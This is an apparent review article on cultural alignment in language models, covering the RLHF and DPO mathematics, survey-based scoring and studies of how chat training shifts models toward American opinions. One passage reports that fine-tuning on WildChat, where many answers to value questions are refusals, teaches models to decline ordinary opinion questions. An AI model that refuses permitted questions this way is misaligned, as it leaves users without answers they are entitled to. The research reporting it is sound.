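# Cultural alignment methods for language models since ChatGPT, and what they inherit from its preference training

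## Cultural alignment and the training of chat models

In research on language models, cultural alignment means how closely a model's answers match the values, norms or knowledge of a cultural group. The group is usually the people of one country, and their views are usually measured by a survey. Interest grew quickly after November 2022, when the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT and people in most of the world began asking the same few systems questions. By June 2023, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues had given survey questions to a chat model from Anthropic, another US company, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

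Researchers have since tried to make models better reflect other populations. Some name a country in the prompt. Others train the model further on survey answers, conversations or people's ratings, and a few groups have built regional models. Most of these methods start from a model that its developer has already tuned to a general set of preferences, and many also use text or judgements from such models. It therefore matters what that earlier training consists of, and whether gains hold outside the settings where researchers first measured them.

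### What counts as a culture

Few researchers in this field say what they mean by culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read more than 90 papers and found an explicit definition in none of them. The papers instead used proxies for culture, with datasets that covered an aspect of life, such as food, etiquette or values, in one region or language. Region stood in for culture in 37 of 90 papers, language in 35, and both together in 17. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, reviewed a wider range of work, with over 375 papers that included research on translation and images. They found that people who build cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. Work on values tends to use country as the proxy, largely because cross-national surveys report their results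 by country. Some researchers study individuals instead. For example, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses prompts that each describe one survey participant in Egypt or the United States by age, education and social class.

Countries are a coarse unit for measuring culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) makes the anthropologists' objection that states are political constructions, and that a test treating each one as a single culture ignores the differences among its people. One of its examples is an exam dataset that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Many researchers acknowledge such limits. Of the 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) reviews, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, and in roughly 37% the researchers themselves called their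 proxy too limited or too coarse. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends reading such proxies as "partial windows", which seems right. A "Nigerian" score in this literature measures a model against the average of Nigerian survey respondents, so it can't show whether the model suits a farmer in Kano as well as a lawyer in Lagos.

Researchers also use the term "cultural alignment" for work on values, norms and factual knowledge. Values are positions on questions that call for a judgement. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a country should stop immigration, and contrasts it with the factual question of what the country's immigration rate is. Norms are what people in a place expect of one another. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025), researchers collected norms for particular countries and then either added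 them to the user's request or trained models on reasoning that applied them. Factual knowledge includes which foods a kosher diet forbids, an example from Chakraborty and colleagues. Within work on values, they also distinguish predicting how a population answers a survey from behaving in keeping with that population's values.

A model can easily meet one of these targets without the other. It could name every dish on a Korean holiday table and still give answers typical of Californians about duty to one's parents. Researchers score factual questions by counting correct answers. Value questions have no right answer, and people in the same country disagree about them, so researchers compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers in that country.

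### From base model to chat model

A chat model begins as a base model, a network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, call a base model a document generator that reflects the biases in its data. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

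Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble prompts with example answers and train the model to make each answer more probable given its prompt. After this stage, the model follows instructions. The examples also determine much else about its behavior, including the tone of its answers and which requests it declines.

The next stage is preference tuning, in which raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, and developers train the model towards the kind of answer raters chose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

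Learning from comparisons is older than ChatGPT. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, trace its rise to 2017 work on games and robotics, where people judged less than 1% of what the learning program did. By 2020 researchers at OpenAI were using it to train models that summarise text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 labellers they surveyed, who were paid to write and compare answers, were "more likely to be White and American".

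The recipe that later developers copied came in March 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT. They started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and did three things:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on labellers' own answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. They had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much the labellers would like it.
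3. They trained the fine-tuned model on about 31,000 further prompts to produce answers with high scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It succeeded in producing answers that labellers preferred. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls InstructGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success made RLHF standard, and in 2026 Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale still describe it as the dominant way of aligning chat models.

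### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about who did the ratings. They hired about 40 contractors through the job platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, with 5% each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and none identified as Middle Eastern. More than 96% of the prompts were in English.

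InstructGPT's raters, or at least those who replied, were mostly not American, contrary to the common picture of American raters teaching ChatGPT American values. That picture may still be right about the values. The researchers picked labellers partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on which text was sensitive and which answers were better. They also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Some of their guidance did try to counter American assumptions, such as telling labellers in the final evaluations that "football" shouldn't mean American football. But when a Bangladeshi contractor applies a San Francisco company's guidelines to English prompts from that company's customers, the resulting ratings don't represent Bangladeshi opinion. Ouyang and colleagues make much the same point under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", where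 they list the labellers, the researchers and OpenAI's customers as influences and claim none of them as the right source of preferences. They suggest training models that particular groups could prompt or fine-tune to represent them, which is roughly what cultural alignment research then set out to do.

Later developers have disclosed less. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI gave no further information about its labellers for GPT-4, the 2023 successor to ChatGPT's original model, or for follow-up work.

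Many developers have also replaced the raters with language models. They give a model instructions and two candidate answers, and use its choice as the preference. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human ranking. In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, the model judges by a short list of written principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that one principle is to choose the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience, so the model has to infer what such an audience would object to.

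Training a chat model on another model's feedback passes one developer's preferences to another. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes how four openly available chat models were trained, three of them on preferences from GPT-4. Anyone who adapts one of those three to a new country therefore starts with judgements that came through GPT-4 from people whom OpenAI has not described.

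### The mathematics of preference tuning

A reward model has to turn comparisons into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that raters prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the first answer's reward is higher by 1.

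The formula has no term for who is rating. Suppose every rater in one country prefers answer A, every rater in another prefers B, and both countries supply the same number of raters. The best-fitting rewards for A and B are then equal, just as they would be if every rater were indifferent. If the first country supplies 80% of the raters, A gets the higher reward everywhere, including in the second country.

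RLHF then trains the model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, normally taken straight after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized; Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and because without the penalty the trained model can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

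They also show what the ideal result looks like:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best attainable model is the reference model reweighted by reward. An answer that the reference model makes very improbable needs a very large reward to become common.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation round, writing the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula. $Z(x)$ cancels, and with it goes the need for a separate reward model. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ by minimising

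$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's log-ratio, $\rho(y)$, is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.

The penalty is no longer an explicit term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it still applies implicitly through the reference model in each log-ratio.

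In this invented example, two answers have equal length and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The table gives the natural logarithm of each answer's probability.

| Answer | Reference model | Model in training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −30 | −31 | −1 |

When training starts, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. At the point in the table, the chosen answer is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one is 0.37 times as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 3. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.3, and the sigmoid of that gives a preference probability of about 0.57, so the loss has fallen to 0.55.

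The rejected answer is still about 8,000 times as probable as the chosen one, down from about 160,000 times at the start. DPO measures the change from the reference model, regardless of how much further the chosen answer has to rise to become the more probable one. This pair also has less influence as training goes on, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model orders it relative to the reference, and that weight has already dropped from 0.50 to 0.43. The chosen answer would become more probable than the rejected one only once the gap in log-ratios passed 12, when the loss would be about 0.26. If the reference model leans heavily towards one country's way of answering, DPO can therefore count a pair as ordered the way a rater elsewhere prefers, even though what the model produces changes little.

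Some methods, such as simple preference optimization (SimPO), drop the reference model. As Bhatia and colleagues describe it, SimPO compares the two answers' probabilities directly, adjusting for length, and requires a set margin between them. Training still usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

### Scoring answers against a survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values, in repeated waves to track changes. Cultural alignment researchers use it to train and test models. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 questions from its seventh wave with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and published the 2,556 questions with each country's distribution of answers as GlobalOpinionQA. A typical question asks whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce,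 with options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. As Ryan and colleagues point out, pollsters asked most of the questions in only a few countries, so comparisons across many countries rely on far fewer questions.

To score a model against a country, researchers present each question with lettered options and record the probability that the model gives to each letter. For the country, they take the share of respondents who picked each option. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies Asian public opinion, weights respondents so that the sample better resembles the population. The score is the similarity between the two distributions, averaged over all questions.

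The usual measure is Jensen-Shannon distance. *CultureBank* (2024) writes it out for GlobalOpinionQA:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Similarity is 1 minus this distance. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose that 60% of a country's respondents agree with a statement and 40% disagree, and that two models answer as follows.

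| Invented model | Agree | Disagree | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.91 |

For Model A, the midpoint $M$ is 75% and 25%. The two divergences from it are 0.078 and 0.105, their average is 0.091, and the square root of that is 0.30. Model A favors the majority's answer and Model B favors neither, yet Model B scores much better because the measure rewards a spread of probabilities close to the spread of human answers. This matters for any comparison of chat models with base models, since Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF tend to spread probability less evenly over the options. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

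Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Ryan and colleagues subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 1. The divergence, as *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defines it, is the Jensen-Shannon distance without the square root. On that scale Model A would get 0.91 and Model B 0.99. Researchers also dispute how much survey answers reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere, and Durmus and colleagues themselves warn that these surveys were not designed for language models.

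### Dependence and transfer

Dependence, as the word is used from here on, is what a cultural method takes from ChatGPT-era training. It has four forms:

- Starting model: the method begins with a model that a developer has already tuned as a chat assistant. Prompting depends on it entirely, since it changes nothing in the model.
- Training text: the method trains on text that a chat model wrote. WildChat, a popular SFT dataset, consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and a model that imitates the replies takes on their manner and opinions as well.
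- Judge: a chat model decides which answers are better, or which examples are good enough to train on.
- Training objective: the method uses the preference-tuning mathematics, with its single ranking for all raters and, usually, its pull towards a reference model.

A method can have one form of inheritance without the others. Tülu 2 DPO, one of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues describe, started from the Llama 2 base model, which had no chat training. However, its SFT data included text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, its preferences came from GPT-4, and its objective was DPO. Conversely, researchers who tune a finished chat model on native speakers' ratings use human judges but inherit their starting model.

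Transfer, meaning whether a gain carries over, has three senses. A gain can carry from one culture to another, so that a model trained on Egyptian answers also comes closer to Jordanian ones. It can carry from one test to another within a culture, so that a model with better survey scores for Egypt also handles Egyptian etiquette better in conversation. Or the training method can carry to a new culture, so that researchers who collect new data in Vietnam and repeat the training get a similar improvement there. Success in one sense does not imply success in the others. For example, a method might work in every country where researchers collect data, while each resulting model improves only for its own country.

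Transfer between tests is the easiest kind to overstate because the tests overlap. About one in seven GlobalOpinionQA questions comes from the WVS, so a model trained on WVS answers may have had some of these questions in its training data. Most of the other questions use the same multiple-choice survey format.

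## How ordinary chat training changed whom nine open models agree with

Durmus and colleagues tested only a finished chat model, so they could not tell whether its closeness to American opinion came from its initial training text or its later chat training. Ryan and colleagues gave the same tests to models before and after chat training. They used nine existing models. Two are base models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 from the US company Meta and Mistral from the French company Mistral AI. Developers had built the other seven from these two. Four of the seven are finished chat models, and three are intermediate versions saved after SFT but before preference tuning. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat.

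| Chat model | Base model | SFT text | Who judged the answers | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Undisclosed | People | RLHF with PPO |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Mixture, including ShareGPT | GPT-4 | DPO |
| Zephyr Beta | Mistral | UltraChat | GPT-4 | DPO |
| Starling LM | Mistral | Mixture, including ShareGPT | GPT-4 | PPO |

Starling's developers started from OpenChat 3.5, a chat model that another team had built from Mistral. Three of the four models were trained using GPT-4 as a judge, and some of the SFT text for Tülu and Starling also came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. Only Llama 2 Chat was trained on people's ratings, which Meta has kept private.

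A result that appears in all four models is unlikely to come from one developer's training method. But when two of the models differ, we can't tell whether the text, the judge or the algorithm is responsible, because all three vary between models. As a further check, Ryan and colleagues ran the tests on base and chat versions of two Chinese models, Qwen1.5 from Alibaba and Yi from 01.AI.

### Dialects and languages

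The first test used transcripts of a guessing game like Taboo, in which one player describes a secret word without saying forbidden words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Ryan and colleagues cut each transcript off just before the correct guess and had the model supply the word. Among the base models, Llama 2 got about 5% right and Mistral about 8%, with little difference between dialects.

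Chat training improved results in all three English dialects, but not equally. The supervised fine-tuning that turned Mistral into OpenChat 3.5, Starling's starting model, added 36.3 percentage points in American English, 27.9 in Nigerian English and 20.3 in Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed results much less, though it gave Zephyr a further significant gain in American English.

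The small gap at the start is weak evidence that base models handle the dialects equally well, because a model that fails more than nine times in ten has little room to do better with one group than another. The unequal gains are harder to dismiss, although they were not always largest for American English. Yi gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian.

Ryan and colleagues then ran two tests in nine languages, from Arabic to Telugu. On a multiple-choice reading test, scores improved significantly in most languages after chat training and got significantly worse in none. On the other test, where the model had to copy the answer to a question out of a paragraph, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models did worse in Bengali, by 0.8 to 12.7 points.

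The SFT data may explain these results. Tülu's developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of its data was in other languages. Of the roughly 170,000 non-English samples that Ryan and colleagues traced, 141,970 came from ShareGPT. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English and had no examples in Bengali, while Tülu's had 71. This explanation fits the results well, but nobody retrained Tülu without the ShareGPT conversations to confirm it. If it is right, some of Tülu's ability in Korean and Indonesian comes from conversations that people had with ChatGPT in those languages and then shared.

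### Opinions in seven countries

To compare opinions, Ryan and colleagues used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in each of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. The prompt named no country, so the test measured the opinions a model expresses by default. They scored how similar the model's answers were to each country's, then subtracted each other country's score from the United States' score. The table gives this American lead for Llama 2, in percentage points.

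| Compared with | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models showed similar trends. Every base model was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, and the reverse was true of every chat model. The models also agreed more with Americans than with Brazilians, Germans or Australians, and the size of that gap hardly changed between the base and chat versions.

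Answers to one of the questions, on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, suggest why Germany and Australia kept pace. Drinking was unacceptable to 86% of respondents in Jordan and 69% in Nigeria, but to only 16% in the United States, 14% in Germany and 10% in Australia. A model can't move towards American answers on such a question without also moving towards German and Australian ones. Brazil fits this explanation less well, since 47% of Brazilians called drinking unacceptable.

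These figures are differences between scores, so they don't show that chat models moved away from Nigerians. A model could move closer to both countries and still favor the United States more than before. The base models' lean towards Nigeria may also have little to do with Nigerian views, because a base model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options will most closely match the most divided public.

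*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) argues that findings of Western bias reflect how researchers survey the models, often with ten questions in English, more than the models' training data. This criticism applies less to Ryan and colleagues, who used far more questions and kept them the same at each stage. But they also asked in English, and a base model may handle the multiple-choice format differently from a chat model.

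In the opinion test, the answers of Yi, a Chinese model, were further from Chinese opinion, relative to American opinion, after chat training than before. The relative position of Qwen, also Chinese, stayed about the same or moved the same way, depending on the country. The shift can therefore happen without American developers and, at least in Yi's case, without preference tuning, because 01.AI had used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

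### Later comparisons

The nine models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards. The closest later comparison, Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), uses a model ten times the size. It follows the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model through each stage of its training into the chat model Tülu 3. Ziaei had each version predict how real WVS respondents in 12 countries answered six questions, given a short description of each person that included their country, age, religion and broad values.

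The main measure was spread, the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones. A score of 1 means the simulated people disagree with each other as much as the real people do. Ziaei compared five "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) with seven others, including Nigeria, China and Bangladesh.

| Training stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
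|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final model | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model exaggerated disagreement equally in both groups. After SFT, simulated people outside the WEIRD countries disagreed less than half as much as real ones, and later training restored little of the difference. This agrees with Ryan and colleagues that chat training treats national publics unequally, but Ziaei measured how varied the answers were rather than how American they were. The average size of the errors was similar for the two groups, so the chat models' main failure outside the WEIRD countries was to understate disagreement within a public, for example among Nigerians.

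Developers would want some of that loss. On a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, where 1 means never, GPT-4o gave the same answer for every simulated person, while real Kenyans averaged 3.44. Few people would want a chatbot's advice to reflect the Kenyan average, but a researcher using the model to study Kenya would need its answers to match it.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a more general pattern in 13 pairs of base and chat models, using 20 datasets that included GlobalOpinionQA. On questions where people mostly agreed, chat training improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. The paper did not break this result down by country, so it can't confirm the shift towards the United States.

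They had chat models state percentages in words, because this matched human answers much better than the probabilities of the answer letters did. Ryan and colleagues used letter probabilities for every model, so some of the change they measured may come from how chat models express an answer. But that alone would not explain why the United States gained on Jordan but not on Germany.

Preference tuning has had less consistent effects when researchers control it. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) further tuned five chat-trained models on preferences judged by either people or a GPT model. They then compared the models' predictions with WVS answers from 59 countries. Most of the tuned models were no more accurate than before, and accuracy usually stayed as uneven between countries or became more so. Tuning on human judgements generally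 reduced accuracy less than tuning on AI judgements. That gives some reason to worry about GPT-4 as a judge, but these experiments did not test the larger step from a base model to a first chat model.

Jian and colleagues also found that finished chat models tend towards American answers even when the prompt names another country. More than 95% of Iraqi respondents say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, a Chinese chat model, predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of all questions, its predictions for Iraqis were closer to real American answers than to real Iraqi ones.

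In other tests, chat training moved models in different directions. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference, such as a guest in India who wants to start eating before the host. Chat training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to side with the individual, but it made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to side with the custom. If siding with the individual is the more American answer, chat training moved only some of these models toward it.

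Larger and newer chat models still match public opinion in some countries much better than in others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) ranks countries by how closely their opinions match the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. China is among the bottom six, along with Jordan, Egypt, Libya, Bangladesh and Myanmar. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared models with opinion in India and the United States on 94 questions, and every global model it tested was closer to American opinion. Neither comparison includes base models, so neither can show how much of the difference chat training caused.

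### Opinions about countries

Ryan and colleagues also studied whether preference training favors America, which is different from agreeing with Americans. They examined the reward model that Starling's developers had trained on GPT-4's preferences. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score each of 181 countries as the answer to each question. They reversed the scores for negative questions, such as which country has the worst food.

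On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries, and only Morocco ranked higher. For the 21 countries in a Gallup poll of Americans, the model's ranking closely matched the respondents', with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. The full ranking does not fit a simple preference for the West, since Botswana came fifth, Senegal seventh, and Germany just below Jordan and Eswatini.

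The reward model's values may come from GPT-4's judgements, the obvious candidate, or from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep value differences from their base models even when trained on the same preference data. Ryan and colleagues examined only one reward model, so they could not separate the two influences.

The bias also did not reach the language model that Starling's developers trained with those rewards. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again, this time by the probability each language model assigned to the same answers. Starling LM's ranking stayed close to those of OpenChat and the Mistral base model, and had little in common with the reward model's. They attribute this to preference tuning having included few questions of this kind. A reward model affects a language model only through the answers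 it scores during training, so a bias about flags or food may never have an effect.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a different conclusion about international disputes. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and had each model choose which country acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Chat training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models toward it, while the fourth, Yi, moved slightly against China. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

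The evidence for a general pattern is weak. Six of seven models moving towards their makers' side could easily happen by chance, and the Mistral base model put almost no probability on either answer, which makes its starting point unreliable. Qwen's change is too large to dismiss in this way.

The two findings can both be true. Ryan and colleagues compared rankings of 181 countries, and a large change in a model's view of China would barely alter such a ranking. Their questions were also mostly about general preferences, tourism and quality of life, where Alibaba has less reason to care about the answer than in a dispute over Chinese airspace. A model can also favor China in a dispute without answering as Chinese people do. The earlier Qwen1.5 came no closer to Chinese survey respondents, relative to Americans, after Alibaba's chat training.

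## Which training stage sets the values a model expresses

Ryan and colleagues compared models that other teams had trained, so the data, the judge and the algorithm often changed together. Bhatia and colleagues trained their own models, which let them change one thing at a time. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Each went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference tuning, and they tested saved copies along the way.

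### Measuring a model's stance

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people from 75 countries had with language models. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the opening prompts as questions, grouped them by subject, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty.

Each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, giving a probability for each label. A model's value on a topic is the average probability of each label across that topic's questions. Bhatia and colleagues use "drift magnitude" for how much an average changes during a training stage. For example, a drift of +0.38 for "neutral" means the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points. Drift time is the fraction of the stage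 that passes before the average comes close to its highest or lowest point.

GPT-4o seems accurate enough to classify the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers. A bigger problem is that some topics are vague. It is unclear what supporting "elections and politics" means, for example, so the results for abortion, immigration and climate action are the easiest to interpret. The test also doesn't compare the model's answers with any country's opinions, so it can show when a model picks up a stance but not whose stance it is.

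### Imitating OpenAI's models

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, in separate runs. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, the collection of GPT-3.5 conversations, and about 47,000 training examples from Alpaca. Alpaca is almost entirely synthetic. Its creators gave 175 human-written examples to text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and had it generate the rest.

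Training on WildChat made models more neutral, while training on Alpaca made them more supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral answers by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the model's support for immigration by 0.15 and left neutral answers almost unchanged, at +0.01. The same pattern appeared on other topics.

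The datasets lean the same way. Bhatia and colleagues searched each one for examples close in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stance. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Refusals therefore make up roughly 45% of the WildChat examples on these topics.

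Models can therefore pick up values from copied ChatGPT text. OpenAI used preference tuning to shape how GPT-3.5 handled sensitive questions, and users then published its replies. Fine-tuning a base model on those replies teaches it to decline the same questions, even if the developer never collects ratings or runs a preference-tuning algorithm. The developer may not intend this, since people use WildChat and Alpaca mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

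Training on text from OpenAI models doesn't instill one fixed set of values, however. WildChat and Alpaca both contain such text, but they pushed the same Llama model in different directions. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the models that wrote the answers, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and size. WildChat's users asked opinionated questions of their own, while Alpaca consists mostly of set tasks, and the WildChat training set was more than five times as large. Having both OpenAI models answer the same prompts would separate these influences.

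### Preference tuning on common datasets

Bhatia and colleagues next tuned the models on two widely used preference datasets, using PPO, DPO and SimPO on each. In UltraFeedback, an AI judge rated answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference tuning causes "minimal to no value drift". The table gives their results for UltraFeedback on three topics.

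| Topic | Algorithm | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
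| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Some of these changes are more than minimal. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, both more than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to Llama's support for immigration. Neutral answers also fell in every row, possibly because UltraFeedback's judge gave refusals low marks, so tuning on its ratings undid some of the reticence models had learned from WildChat.

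Bhatia and colleagues also cite low drift times as evidence of little change, but a low drift time only shows that the change came early. SFT on WildChat had a drift time of 0.09 and produced a larger shift than anything in the table. It would be more accurate to say that preference tuning on UltraFeedback changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but sometimes as much as SFT on Alpaca.

SFT always came first in these experiments, so part of its effect may come from the order. A base model has no settled way of answering questions, and whichever stage teaches it one may have the most influence. Still, the finding agrees with Ziaei's, where simulated people outside rich Western countries lost most of their disagreement during SFT. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and others, who found a similar pattern for safety behavior in Google's Gemini, a far larger model.

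### The gap between chosen and rejected answers

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that thousands of preferences do so little to a model's values because the two answers in a pair usually express the same values. For example, if a user asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, both answers might list arguments on each side without taking a position, and the judge might pick the one with the clearer structure. Training on that pair would mostly affect how the model structures its answers and barely change the values it expresses about immigration.

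To check this, they had GPT-4o label the stance of both answers in preference pairs related to their topics, then measured the distance between the two sets of stance probabilities, which they call the value gap. The gap was very small for most pairs in both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. People rated HH-RLHF and an AI model rated UltraFeedback, so AI judges overlooking values can't be the only reason for the small gap.

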